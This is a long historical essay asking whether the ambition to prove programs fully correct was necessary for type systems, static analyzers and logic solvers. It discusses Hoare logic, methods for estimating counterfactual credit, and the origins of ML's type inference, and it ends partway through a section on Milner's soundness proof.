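# Were Grand Verification Ambitions Necessary for the Practical Byproducts of Formal Methods?

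## Fully correct software as a research goal, and the dispute over its byproducts

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, analyzing and proving properties of software and hardware. Their most demanding use is proving full functional correctness, meaning that a program does everything its specification says, for every input. Testing cannot establish this because programmers can try only some of the inputs. From the late 1960s, some computer scientists hoped to make such proofs the normal standard for software and organized research projects around that aim. The phrase "grand verification ambition" refers to both the aim and the projects.

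Most software still runs without any such proof. But three kinds of tool with some roots in the same research are now widely used, and these are the byproducts in dispute. A type system is a set of rules by which a compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) rejects programs that would misuse values, for instance by adding a number to a list. A static analyzer examines code without running it, to find errors or prove limited properties. *Verification and Formal Methods* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) describes a range of analyzers, from lint, a 1970s Unix utility that flags potential defects in C programs, to much stronger tools such as Astrée, which proved automatically that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 contains no run-time errors. Finally, a SAT solver decides whether any assignment of values makes a formula of true-or-false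 variables true, and an SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") extends the search to numbers, arrays and other data.

Would these tools exist if nobody had tried to prove whole programs correct? An answer has to start from what the attempt involved.

### Proving a program correct

The idea is about as old as the stored-program computer. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) begins with a talk that Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in 1949. Turing proposed that the programmer write down definite assertions about a routine, which a checker could confirm individually and which together would imply that the whole routine was correct. His example was a program that computed factorials.

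A simpler example comes from the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, who published it in 1969. The program divides one whole number, x, by another, y, using only subtraction, and leaves the quotient in q and the remainder in r:

    r := x;  q := 0;
    while y ≤ r do
        r := r − y;  q := 1 + q

The sign ":=" means "takes the value of". With x = 17 and y = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3. The loop then stops because 5 is greater than 2, and the answer is 3 remainder 2. This run is a test, and it shows only that the program gives the right answer for 17 and 5.

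A proof for all inputs needs three assertions. The precondition, which must hold before the program starts, is here only that every variable ranges over the nonnegative integers. The postcondition, which must hold at the end, is that x = r + y·q and r < y. The loop invariant, which stays true however many times the loop runs, is that x = r + y·q.

The proof then has three steps. First, before the loop begins, r equals x and q equals 0, so the invariant amounts to x = x + y·0, which is true. Second, if the invariant holds before a pass through the loop, it also holds afterwards. The pass replaces r by r − y and q by 1 + q, so the invariant holds afterwards if x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q) holds beforehand, and the right-hand side multiplies out to r + y·q, which gives the original invariant. The loop body runs only when y ≤ r, so the subtraction never goes below zero. Third, the loop stops only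 when r is less than y, which together with the invariant gives the postcondition.

If y is 0, however, the condition 0 ≤ r is always true, subtracting 0 changes nothing, and the program runs forever. The proof is still valid because it describes the result only on the assumption that the program finishes, and Hoare noted that he had established a necessary but not a sufficient condition for correctness. To prove that the program finishes, one adds y > 0 to the precondition and observes that r then shrinks on every pass and cannot shrink indefinitely.

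That last argument follows a method that the computer scientist Robert Floyd had already published in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*. Floyd (1967) attached a proposition to each arrow of a flowchart and gave a rule for each kind of box, so that if the proposition on the way in is true, the proposition on the way out must also be true. He credited the underlying ideas to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. He also saw that a machine might do much of the work. The programmer would supply the propositions for the entrances and for one arrow in each innermost loop, and a verifying program would fill in the rest and try to prove them.

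In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare extended the method from flowcharts to ordinary program text, with one axiom for assignment and a few rules for combining statements. In the same year, James King completed a doctoral thesis at Carnegie-Mellon on a program that attempted such proofs automatically. Progress after that was slow. Deutsch described another such system in *An Interactive Program Verifier* (1973) and knew of only one other published system, King's. The programmer still had to supply an assertion for every loop, which Deutsch considered a substantial intellectual task.

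In the 1969 paper that presented his logic for proving programs correct, Hoare also predicted that the practical advantages of such proofs would eventually outweigh the difficulties. Testing, he wrote, often took more than half the time spent on a programming project, and some errors could do almost incalculable harm, such as a lost spacecraft, a crashed aeroplane or even a world war. He admitted that the practice would not spread until much more powerful proof techniques arrived, and that for the time being it would be hard even for very good programmers. He still held to the goal in 2003, when he proposed a "verifying compiler" as a challenge for the whole field, though in *Retrospective* (Hoare 2009) he had second thoughts about parts of the 1969 paper.

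### How much software has a proof

The best recent count comes from Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*. Between December 2020 and October 2021, they found 65 candidate systems through a literature search and a questionnaire. They kept the 32 that had been mathematically proved to have certain required properties and were in real use or at least publicly available. They could confirm that 21 of the 32 were still active.

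Even 32 is too high a count of the systems that have reached the original goal. For eight of them, the survey lists only security, safety or liveness properties (liveness means, roughly, that the system does not get stuck), which is less than full functional correctness. And 22 of the project teams relied on some unverified element. CoCon, a system for managing conference paper reviews, shows the risk. Its developers had proved confidentiality properties of its core, but the second conference to use it still turned up a bug in the web interface, which the proof did not cover, that could have exposed private information.

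Where proofs do exist, the software can be very reliable. CompCert is a C compiler in which most translation steps have been proved to preserve the program's meaning. A testing tool called Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two standard open-source compilers, but none in the verified parts of CompCert after six years of processor time. CompCert took about six person-years of work, and the code it produces runs 10–20% slower than GCC's optimized code. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 took about 31 person-years for somewhat over 10,000 lines of code.

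Huang and colleagues are optimistic about the technology, and they report that redoing a proof after a change takes far less effort than the original proof. They still describe formal verification as "not mainstream", chiefly because each project needs at least one expert. Their count is now several years old and will have missed some commercial systems whose owners publish nothing. But the true figure would have to be several orders of magnitude larger for proof to be the normal standard for software.

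### Four possible answers

The ambition to produce fully correct software fell well short, but the byproducts are widespread. Several quite different histories fit that outcome, and telling them apart requires asking what would have happened to a given tool without that ambition.

The necessity answer is that without the ambition, the tool would never have appeared. The acceleration answer is that it would have appeared later. The redundancy answer is that it would have appeared at about the same time because of engineering demand, which is pressure from people who build compilers, chips, operating systems or other products and don't aim for full proof. The delay answer is that it would have appeared sooner, because the ambition took up talent and money that would otherwise have gone into something more modest and more useful.

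The answer may differ for each of the three byproducts. Acceleration could mean that a tool arrived two years sooner or forty years sooner, and in the forty-year case the grand ambitions were, for practical purposes, close to necessary.

### Hoare's account of the debt

The classic statement of what practice owes to the research is Hoare's (1996) lecture *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* Hoare began by conceding that the pessimists of the 1970s, whose warnings had helped launch the research on program correctness, were wrong. Telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines of code and taking thousands of updates a year. According to an analysis by Mackenzie that Hoare cited, software errors caused only about ten of the several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers.

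Proof could not explain the reliability, because hardly anyone had used it. "Formal methods and proof play a small direct role in large scale programming", he wrote. The reliability came from methods that other engineers would recognize, such as design reviews, planned testing, the steady removal of errors from products already in use, and defensive over-engineering. He had himself forecast in 1969 that proving would win on cost, but he did not think researchers should be blamed for early predictions made to justify funding.

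He claimed that the debt is indirect. He argued that general engineering discipline works only where people understand the field they apply it to, and that theory had supplied much of that understanding in programming. He gave three main examples.

Hoare considered structured programming, the practice of writing programs without jumps, the most spectacular of these. A jump, or "goto", sends execution to another labelled point in the program, and a program full of jumps is hard to follow. Hoare wrote that the decisive breakthrough at IBM was a theorem by Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini, which implies that jump-free code can in principle carry out any task. Senior managers could then require structured programming without fearing that some program would be impossible to write.

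His next example was strict type checking. The operations on each type obey simple axioms, like those of the matching branch of mathematics, and a compiler can check that every variable holds only values of its declared type. He thought this assurance vital in very large programs that many people keep changing.

He also credited theory with information hiding, the principle that one part of a program should conceal its internal workings from the rest. An early form appeared in Algol 60, a programming language of 1960, where a local variable exists only within its own block of code. Hoare traced the idea to predicate logic, where the n in "for every n, n + 1 is greater than n" likewise has no meaning outside that sentence. Simula 67 extended the principle from single variables to whole modules.

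### Testing the example of structured programming

Structured programming is the best of the three to check, because Hoare gave a definite account of it and there are documents from the time.

The order of events does not favour a strong reading. Böhm and Jacopini published their theorem in 1966, before Floyd's paper, and it concerns which programs one can express, not how to prove them correct. The structured loop was older still, and when Hoare needed one for his logic in 1969, he adapted the "while" notation of Algol 60. He also listed labels and jumps among the features that presented "real difficulty" for proof, which gave people interested in proof a reason to avoid them. But this difficulty was specific to his text-based version of the method. In Floyd's flowcharts a jump is just another arrow, so someone who wanted to prove programs correct in 1967 had no particular need to abolish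 it.

Deutsch, who was building a verifier and had reason to promote verification, wrote in 1973 that structured programming would probably be more valuable than verification in the short run. He added that organizations were already adopting structured programming to hold down software costs. He treated the two as alternatives, and thought structured programming could only make errors less likely, whereas verification offered real security. His account attributes the adoption to engineering demand. This is compatible with Hoare's story about IBM, since managers may have wanted lower costs and also needed the theorem to reassure them.

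The best point on Hoare's side is Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist whom Deutsch named as the source of the approach. Dijkstra cared a great deal about correctness. Apt and Olderog describe how Hoare drew on Dijkstra's structured programming in 1972 when he developed a program together with its proof, and how Dijkstra took the same idea further in a 1976 book. Without that interest in proof, perhaps the most effective advocate of structured code would have argued for it less forcefully, or later. That would mean the ambition to verify software sped up the spread of structured code. It is weak evidence that the ambition was necessary, because the loop, the theorem and the cost pressure all had other origins.

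### A debt to theory and a need for the ambition

Hoare defended theory, which is a weaker position than defending the ambition of full proof. Even if a tool drew heavily on work toward full proof, it might have been developed another way, so that ambition may not have been necessary.

Much of the theory Hoare cited also owed nothing to the ambition of fully correct software. Predicate logic is far older than computers, and the designers of Algol 60 had finished their work years before Floyd and Hoare published. Turing's talk had already expressed the wish for correct programs, but it was not a research program. Hoare himself separated the theory's usefulness from the ambition. He wrote that working out the proof rules for a language feature gives objective support to a judgement about whether the feature is good, whether or not anyone later uses the rules on real code.

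His one claim that sounds like necessity is that formalisation and proof had "played an essential role in validating and progressing the research". Read strictly, this concerns a method that researchers used to check their own ideas, and a language designer could use it without expecting ordinary programmers ever to prove anything. One could reply that hardly anyone would have worked out proof rules without hoping to prove programs. That seems true of Floyd and Hoare, and it is probably the best argument for giving the ambition some credit. But the argument applies only to ideas that used their rules, which excludes the earlier local variables of Algol 60 but may include later work on modules.

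*There Was No Formal Methods Winter* (2021), an essay in the software newsletter Computer Things, lists testing, code review, safer languages and object-oriented programming as competitors of formal methods. The essayist argues that many of them came from people struggling with practical problems, and that they won because they gave more correctness for the money. Two of these examples are awkward for Hoare, who had credited theory with both strict type checking, a large part of what makes a language safer, and Simula 67, which introduced the classes of object-oriented programming. However, the essayist admits to writing from memory, and in his passage on types Hoare explains why type checking is useful but doesn't say who first built it or what they wanted it for.

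## How to test whether an ambition was necessary

A historian who established who first built type checking, and why, would know the tool's historical source but not whether that source was necessary. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed nearly simultaneous patent applications for the telephone. The telephone industry grew out of Bell's work, so Bell is its source. But if Bell had dropped the project, Gray would still have filed, and people would probably have had telephones at about the same time.

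A trail of citations from Hoare's 1969 paper to a tool in use today would show that the ambition to prove programs correct was one source of the tool. To show that the ambition was necessary, one would also have to rule out other ways somebody might have arrived at the tool. An ambition can also matter a great deal without leaving any citations, for instance if the person who later builds the tool was trained on a project that pursued it.

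### How an ambition reaches a tool

An ambition can affect a tool through four channels: money, problems to solve, concepts and trained people.

Money is the easiest influence to trace, because funders keep accounts. When someone who hopes for fully correct software pays for a project that produces a tool, the test is whether anyone else would have paid for similar work, and how soon.

An ambition also gives researchers problems to solve. The verifying program that Floyd imagined must repeatedly check whether one logical formula follows from another, so anyone building it has a reason to look for a fast automatic method. But if chip designers needed the same method, the ambition was not the only reason to look for it.

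Concepts are harder to trace. Someone who wants to check only that a program never divides by zero can use loop invariants, and may have learned about them from a textbook that cites no sources.

A student who learns logic and compiler design to prove programs correct can later use the same skills at a company to build a tool that only finds bugs. But if nobody had cared about proof, that student would still have trained in something, perhaps ordinary compiler work, and that training might have led to the same tool.

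Any of these channels can also delay useful tools. Money for full proof may come out of the budget for simpler checkers, and a gifted programmer may spend ten years on a verifier that nobody uses. A count of grants, papers and students therefore measures how much activity an ambition caused, not whether useful tools arrived any sooner.

### Credit as years gained

A better measure is time. The credit that an ambition deserves for a tool is the tool's yearly value, multiplied by the number of years by which the ambition advanced it, averaged over the possible alternative histories:

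    credit = V × (p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + p₃a₃ + …)

V is the yearly value. Each p is the probability of one alternative history without the ambition, and the a beside it is how many years later the tool arrives in that history than it actually did. If the tool arrives sooner, a is negative, so an ambition that mostly delayed the tool gets negative credit.

Here is an invented example. A tool is worth 100 units a year and has been in use for 20 years. Without the ambition, there is a 50% chance that it would have come 5 years later, a 30% chance that it would have come at the same time, and a 20% chance that it would have come 3 years sooner. The expected advance is

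    0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1.9 years

which is worth 190 units. Someone who credited the ambition with all 20 years of use would arrive at 2,000 units, more than ten times as much.

The result is very sensitive to the chance that nobody else would ever have built the tool, which is also the hardest probability to estimate. Suppose that in the 50% case nobody would have built it within the 20 years. The expected advance becomes 0.5 × 20 − 0.2 × 3, or 9.4 years, and the credit rises to 940 units.

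The formula treats the yearly value as constant, which it rarely is. If a tool arrived five years early but computers were still too slow to run it, those five years were worth almost nothing. The formula also leaves out the resources spent pursuing the ambition.

Official auditors have used a cruder version of the same idea. The National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001) evaluated two decades of US Department of Energy research for Congress. In the method chapter, *Framework for the Study*, the committee reasoned that if a technology was profitable enough to attract private firms, someone would eventually have introduced a comparable improvement. It therefore assumed that the department's programs had brought technologies to market five years early. The committee applied this figure to all of them by convention and did not derive it from the history of any one technology.

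The National Academies committee also advised that evaluators should usually leave out unintended improvements unrelated to a program's objectives, because the government might have got side benefits from spending the money elsewhere. This rule is awkward for any argument from byproducts. The warning is fair, since large research programs tend to produce something useful, and a funder choosing between two of them should care about the difference. But if a program is known mostly for its byproducts, an evaluator can hardly ignore them. It is better to include, among the alternative histories, some in which the money and the people went to other work and produced the tool sooner.

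### The value of a tool over its substitutes

The yearly value in the formula should count only what a tool adds beyond the alternatives. If a static analyzer disappeared, programmers would do more testing and code review, and they would still catch some of the errors.

Robert Fogel's 1964 book on American railroads is the classic demonstration of how much this can matter. Many people believed that railroads were responsible for the country's economic expansion in the nineteenth century. Fogel asked what the economy of 1890 would have looked like if nobody had invented them.

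According to National Review, he imagined the freight moving by canal, river and wagon. Because wagons were expensive, he calculated that farming would have paid only within about forty miles of a navigable waterway. He then drew forty-mile zones around the waterways, including some abandoned canals, which covered 76 percent of the farmland of the time. He also considered the possible gains from digging about 5,000 miles of new canals.

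Fogel estimated that railroads contributed at most 5 percent of gross product in 1890, a figure that the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* calls "decidedly underwhelming". By that estimate, Americans without railroads would have reached the income per head of January 1890 about three months later.

Economists call this kind of estimate a social saving, and Leunig, reviewing the method, treats Fogel's work as its pioneering application. McClelland (1968), in *Railroads, American Growth, and the New Economic History*, criticized the measurements Fogel relied on and those in Albert Fishlow's similar study of the year 1859.

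One difficulty is that nobody can observe what boats would have charged if they had had to carry all the railroads' freight as well as their own. If they would have charged much more than they did in 1890, the railroads were worth more than Fogel thought.

The main objection is that a saving on freight in a single year leaves out the knock-on effects. Cheap transport changed where people settled and which businesses were worth starting, and some of those businesses may have produced inventions of their own. An estimate for a logic solver would omit similar effects if programmers had built new kinds of tool on top of it. Fogel's figure is best read as the direct saving, and the full effect could be much larger. Even so, his study showed that a technology that is used everywhere can still be much easier to replace than people assume.

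### What independent invention can show

Fogel's method helps estimate a tool's value. The most direct evidence of when the tool would have appeared anyway is somebody else inventing it independently.

In 1922 the sociologists William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, and asked whether inventions are inevitable. The sociologist Robert Merton later called such cases "multiples" and proposed that all scientific discoveries are multiples in principle. On this view, a discovery with only one discoverer needs explaining. Henry Cavendish's work supports Merton's view. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death and that other scientists made them again.

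Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. The necessary knowledge has to exist, and enough people have to be working on the problem. Historians see the people who succeeded but usually don't know how many others tried and failed. He warned that if funders cut the number of people at work, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable".

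When two people invent the same technique, this shows that an ambition was unnecessary only if the second inventor was independent of the ambition as well as of the first inventor. Suppose two researchers who both hope to prove whole programs correct invent the same technique without knowing of each other. Their case shows that neither researcher was necessary, but not whether the ambition was, because ambitions lead people to work on particular problems and without this one both researchers might have been doing something else.

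According to INSEAD Knowledge, social scientists have argued for decades over whether two inventions are the same, because two people can reach an idea by different routes and describe it in different words. Almost any tool will count as a multiple if it is described loosely enough.

Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists like Ogburn and Thomas's show that multiples happen, but not how often. He therefore looked for studies that had counted them among a whole population of ideas. In structural biology, researchers deposit almost every protein model in a shared data bank before they publish it, so Hill and Stein could see how often separate teams had been working on the same protein. They found that this had happened for 2.9% of proteins. From this and other studies, Clancy put the rate for academic papers at roughly 2–3%. Disputes at the US patent office over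 who had invented something first gave a far lower rate, about 0.02%.

Clancy then supposed that a researcher drops an idea and that someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it in each later year. On that assumption, the chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years is 54–67%. However, ideas that look important in advance attract more people. If the yearly chance of publication is 10%, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after 20 years falls to 12%.

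Even a constant 10% chance per year means waiting ten years on average, so a discovery that was very likely to come anyway could still deserve a lot of credit for coming a decade early. It would be a mistake to apply these percentages to software, since they come mostly from the natural sciences and concern the loss of a single researcher or team. Removing an ambition removes everyone who shared it, which could make the wait longer, but engineers who badly need a tool could make it much shorter.

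Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk are those whose importance nobody can see until later. This suggests that an ambition is most likely to have been necessary for ideas of this kind. Engineering demand works well for tools that engineers know they want, but badly for an idea that looks like pure logic for twenty years before it turns out to be useful. Until then, people need another reason to work on it.

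### Timing, testimony and funding records

Dates are most useful for ruling out an ambition as the source of a tool, since a tool that existed before the ambition cannot have come from it. This is why the "while" loop of Algol 60 counted against a strong reading of Hoare's claims for structured programming. If a tool appeared soon after a burst of research on program proof, that is much weaker evidence that the research led to it, because both may have had the same cause, such as cheaper computers. Missing prerequisites also limit how much sooner a tool could have appeared, however many people wanted it, just as powered flight was impossible before there was a light and powerful engine.

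Inventors can say what they were trying to do and what they had read, and often no other record of this exists. They are less reliable about credit. Merton found that scientists' lives are full of false memories about it. His rule of thumb was that when a biographer says a scientist cared nothing for priority, a priority dispute will probably appear a few pages later. One biographer called the surgeon W. S. Halsted indifferent to priority, but about twenty pages later the biography includes a letter in which Halsted says he anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years.

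Halsted at least knew what he had done and when. An inventor who says that a tool "would never have existed" without a certain project is guessing what other people would have done, and may have a professional interest in the answer. Someone who sells the tool may instead have reason to play down its academic origins.

Funding records show who paid, how much and for what stated purpose. But applicants describe their work in terms the funder likes, so a grant for "program verification" may have paid for something its holder wanted to do anyway. And a record of one payment can't show that nobody else would have paid. The National Research Council had access to the energy department's data and still found no reliable way, in most cases, to determine how much of a benefit to credit to the department.

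Economists can sometimes do better by finding spending that varied for outside reasons. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) used the space rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union to isolate windfall research spending. Work by NASA contractors raised output and employment in space-related manufacturing, but the wider effects were modest. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, reported few signs of broader technological spillovers. These results are a useful check on the many stories about inventions from the moon program, which are biased because they look only at successes. They still can't settle the history of any one tool, because a program with a small total effect could have advanced a single technique by ten years.

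### Whether the counterfactual is too speculative

A skeptic could accept all of this and conclude that the exercise is hopeless, because the evidence is weak and a formula makes guessed probabilities look like measurements. On this view, decision-makers should stick to what actually happened.

*Estimating the Benefits from Buildings Technologies*, by Nicholls, McDonald and Ryan, supports the complaint. It says that whether private firms would eventually have developed the energy department's technologies is an "unknowable question". It also compares two official audits of the same technologies. The department claimed that its software for analyzing buildings' energy use had saved $1.9 billion. The General Accounting Office, which audits programs for Congress, accepted the claim in full, while the National Research Council judged the benefits substantial but impossible to quantify. For heat-saving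 window coatings, the council cut the department's estimate from $23 billion to $8 billion. These auditors were studying recent products with known sales, whereas the early history of a programming technique offers no comparably solid evidence.

But counting only what happened still assumes a counterfactual. A later National Academies report on energy research notes that the value of government funding for a project depends on what would happen without it. Anyone who uses past byproducts to justify funding new research has already assumed what would have happened without the earlier funding. In the invented example, the figure of 2,000 units for 20 years' use is correct only if nobody would otherwise have built the tool in that time. That is a much bolder guess than the three probabilities it replaces.

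A rough estimate can also be good enough. Suppose the research in the example had cost 1,000 units. At 100 units a year, the tool alone would justify that cost only if the expected advance was at least ten years. Estimates of 1.9 and 3 years both fall well short, so there is no need to choose between them. We may have enough evidence to distinguish two years from ten, even if we can't be more precise.

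It helps to fix the alternative histories before estimating how much sooner each tool arrived because of the ambition. Otherwise, an admirer of one tool can imagine a history in which nobody else was trying. The National Academies recommended judging all the energy programs against the same three scenarios, with the same assumptions. The equivalent for software would be to assume, for every tool, that compiler builders and chip designers carried on as before and only the hope of full proof was missing. If the plausible estimates for a tool still range from no advance to twenty years, they should carry little weight in a funding decision.

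## Type systems: theorem proving and ordinary language design

Type systems long predate program proof, so part of their history is easy to settle. The rest is harder because a modern type system combines several inventions. Besides checking for misused values, many compilers work out types that the programmer never wrote down (type inference). For a few languages, a mathematical proof shows that the type checker catches every error of the kind it is meant to catch. Rust, a language for operating systems and other low-level software, uses types to control which part of a program may change or free a piece of memory.

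Work on program proof most plausibly contributed to type inference and to the proofs about type checkers. Both became prominent through ML, a language that the British computer scientist Robin Milner and his colleagues designed in the 1970s to control a theorem prover.

### A command language for a theorem prover

Milner came to theorem proving because he wanted to verify programs. In 1968 he took a research job at Swansea, where he wrote an automatic prover and tried it on the logical conditions that Floyd's method generates. As he told the computer scientist Martin Berger in 2003, the prover couldn't handle them. He also tried to prove things about a chemist's Fortran program, but the chemist had packed all his matrices into one big array for efficiency, which made the proof much harder. Milner came to believe that a machine should help a person find a proof, not search for one on its own.

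At Stanford in 1972, Robin Milner built an interactive system called LCF, named after the "Logic for Computable Functions" that Dana Scott had devised for reasoning about programs. The user stated a goal and broke it into smaller goals with a fixed set of commands. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* describes two weaknesses of this version. Users could not easily add commands, and long proofs filled the computer's roughly one megabyte of memory.

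Milner moved to Edinburgh in 1973 and dealt with both problems in a new version. Users could write their own proof strategies, which he called tactics, in a programming language named ML, for "Meta Language". The system also kept only the theorems and discarded the steps of their proofs.

Because anyone could now program a strategy and the system kept no proof to check afterwards, a mistake in a strategy might produce a false "theorem". Milner's solution was to make theorems an abstract type, whose values a program can create only through a short list of approved operations. For theorems, these operations were the axioms and inference rules of the logic. Pierce (2012), in *Types á la Milner*, gives the example of the rule TRANS, which takes the theorems t₁ = t₂ and t₂ = t₃ and returns the theorem t₁ = t₃.

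Suppose a strategy is meant to prove a = c, but because of a bug it gives TRANS the theorems a = b and d = c. TRANS fails, because b and d don't match. If the strategy skips TRANS and returns the formula a = c as a theorem, the type checker rejects the code, because a formula and a theorem have different types. A faulty strategy can still run forever, stop without a proof, or prove something useless. But it can't produce a false theorem, as long as the axioms are true and the LCF team has programmed the few basic rules correctly.

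Milner considered this protection essential. *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (Gordon, 2015) quotes him as writing that without the type discipline "we could not claim to present a viable methodology". Lisp, the language of the Stanford version, couldn't have provided this protection, because it checked types only while a program was running and had no abstract types.

LCF therefore needed strict types, but not new kinds of types. MacQueen, Harper and Reppy point out in *The History of Standard ML* that the simplest solution would have been a conventional system in which each function works on only one type. Milner wanted to keep the flexibility he was used to in Lisp. Type inference was also convenient in a command language, since people typing at a terminal would rather not declare every type. Theorem proving explains why ML had strict checking and abstract types, but the more original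 parts of its type system came from a wish to keep programming pleasant.

### Type checking before program proof

Strict checking was not new either. IBM's 1956 Fortran manual distinguished whole numbers from floating-point numbers and restricted how programmers could mix them. The compiler needed the distinction to lay out memory and choose machine instructions. *Several Types of Types in Programming Languages* (Martini, 2015) traces the technical use of the word "type" to the report on Algol 58. Martini found no sign that Algol's designers had borrowed the idea from mathematical logic, where Bertrand Russell had used types to avoid paradoxes. Alan Perlis, one of the designers, later said that language design and logic had each taken the same word from English.

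In 1965 Hoare proposed extending types from single values to records, which group several named values together. Records came from business languages such as COBOL. Ole-Johan Dahl and Kristen Nygaard built something similar into Simula to simulate real-world processes. Hoare told Martini in 2014 that he had come to see types as essential for avoiding machine-dependent errors, so that a programmer could understand the results of even a faulty program without knowing how the machine stored its data. He had this concern about debugging several years before he published his logic for proving programs.

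One can still defend Hoare's later claim that type checking was a success for theory. His record types followed John McCarthy's 1961 proposal for building new types out of old ones, which he presented as part of a mathematical theory of computation. But McCarthy's theory would have contributed only the richer types, since compilers were already using simple ones.

Abstract types are a harder case. Barbara Liskov and her students at MIT designed CLU, a language whose "clusters" resemble the abstract types of ML. In *A History of CLU*, Liskov (1992) explains that she wanted a better way to organize large programs. For example, if only a set's own operations can access the array that stores it, a programmer can later replace the array with something faster without changing the rest of the program. She did not use a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what programs mean, as a design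 tool, because she thought the effort would greatly outweigh the benefit. Her group wrote one after the design was complete, and it uncovered no errors.

Program proof influenced CLU, even though its route to abstract types looks like an engineering one. Liskov combined work on modularity with structured programming, whose goal she had described in 1972 as programs "amenable to proofs of correctness". Her group was also very interested in specification and verification. CLU shows that abstract types did not depend on ML, but it leaves open whether they depended on the ambition to verify programs.

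Simula 67 is better evidence. Its classes already grouped data with the procedures that work on the data, and its designers had simulation in mind. Simula let other code reach the data directly, but Liskov mentions that Palme proposed a version that prevented this at about the time she was developing her own ideas. Adding that restriction was a small step, and large programs gave engineers a good reason to take it. The ambition to verify programs probably advanced abstract types by a few years at most. It appears to have been unnecessary for basic type checking, which was in use more than ten years before Hoare's 1969 paper.

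### How a compiler can infer types

Milner (1978) opened *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* by stating that "the aim of this work is largely a practical one". Lisp programmers often wrote functions that worked on many kinds of data, but this flexibility led to obscure bugs. For example, someone could apply a list operation to the wrong thing and end up adding a list to an integer. A strict language such as Algol 68 prevented these bugs but also ruled out the flexible functions. Milner wanted to allow such functions while still preventing the bugs.

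A function that works on many types is called polymorphic. Here is a small one, which applies a function f to a value x and then applies f again to the result:

    twice(f, x) = f(f(x))

If f squares a number, then twice(square, 3) is 81. The programmer has not declared any types, and the compiler can work them out as follows:

1. Give every unknown type a letter. Call the type of f F, the type of x X, the type of the inner result f(x) Y, and the type of the final result R.
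2. The inner call applies f to x and produces f(x). So f must take an X and return a Y, which we write F = X → Y.
3. The outer call applies f to f(x) and produces the final result, so F = Y → R.
4. F can have only one type here, so X → Y and Y → R must be the same. This means that X = Y and Y = R.

All three letters therefore stand for the same type, and the compiler concludes that

    twice : (X → X) × X → X

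twice takes a function from some type X to X and a value of type X, and returns a value of type X. Nothing in the definition determines X, so it can be any type. The programmer can use twice to square a number twice or reverse a piece of text twice. But the compiler rejects twice(length, "abc"), because length takes text and returns a number, and X can't be both. Without the check, the program would run, compute the length of "abc" as 3, and then try to compute the length of 3.

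The method for solving such equations is called unification. Milner took it from J. A. Robinson, who published it in 1965 for automatic theorem proving. Milner added a rule that lets a defined name have several types but keeps a function's parameter to one type within the definition, which MacQueen and colleagues consider the significant innovation in his version. Once the programmer has defined the function `twice`, one line can use it on numbers and the next on text, but its parameter `f` must keep a single type inside the definition.

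Milner reported that the ML type checker, in use for nearly two years, caught a significant proportion of programming errors. The programmers were writing proof strategies, so the practical need he described arose within a project to prove properties of programs.

### Earlier discoveries of the same method

After Milner had done this work, he learned that Hindley had already realized that Robinson's unification would find the most general type of an expression. Hindley's paper, *The Principal Type-Scheme of an Object in Combinatory Logic* (1969), was in a branch of logic that studies the most basic properties of functions. Milner described his own work as an extension of Hindley's method to programming languages.

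The American logician Haskell Curry had found an equivalent method at about the same time as Hindley. Max Newman had published a different algorithm for a closely related problem in 1943. Hindley rediscovered Newman's algorithm in the literature in 2008, according to Henglein's *Notes on the history of type inference* (2010). MacQueen and colleagues report that Milner knew of none of this work when he started.

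So four people found ways to infer types, and three of them, Newman, Curry and Hindley, were working on problems in logic. Type inference passes the test for independent invention because these three did not depend on Milner or on the hope of verifying software, so that ambition was not necessary for the algorithm.

James Morris came closer to a practical tool in his 1968 doctoral thesis at MIT. He wanted a language in which a function's parameters could have different types in different calls, and he showed how to find types by solving equations. Milner called his work a step towards solving Morris's problem. Milner might well have found the method through Morris's thesis and Robinson's paper even if he had been designing an ordinary programming language.

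The best evidence on the other side is how long the idea went unused. Hindley's paper appeared in 1969, and the ML type checker was working by about 1976. Language designers of the time were interested in polymorphism. CLU let programmers define a set of any type, and David Gries and Narain Gehani argued for polymorphic programming in 1977, but they thought programmers should indicate the varying types explicitly. HOPE, another Edinburgh language, got its polymorphic types from ML, as did later languages such as Haskell and OCaml. No one in these examples put polymorphic inference into a compiler without Milner's help.

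ML's spread beyond theorem proving was partly an accident. Milner told Berger that his group "didn't really try" to make a general-purpose language. Luca Cardelli, a graduate student at Edinburgh, wrote a faster version, apparently to process formulas for his thesis. It happened to run on a machine the university used for teaching, and somebody decided to teach ML to undergraduates. By late 1982 at least 23 sites had Cardelli's compiler. If Cardelli had found another language easier to use, type inference might have taken longer to spread, even though LCF existed.

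Theorem-proving work most likely sped up the arrival of polymorphic type inference but was not necessary for it. All the ingredients were available by 1969, but few people knew both the logic and the programming problem. Without that work, another language designer might plausibly have combined them about ten years later, though five or fifteen years would not be surprising. Having inference earlier was mostly a convenience, because programmers without it can write the types themselves, and polymorphism with declared types was already being developed in CLU.

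### What Milner proved about his type checker

A type checker is sound if it misses no error of the kind it checks. Milner proved that the type checker for a small language was sound. He gave every expression a mathematical value, and programs that fail because of a type error got a special value called "wrong", which has no type. A program in this language could fail that way only by using something other than true or false as the condition of an "if", or by applying something that was not a function.

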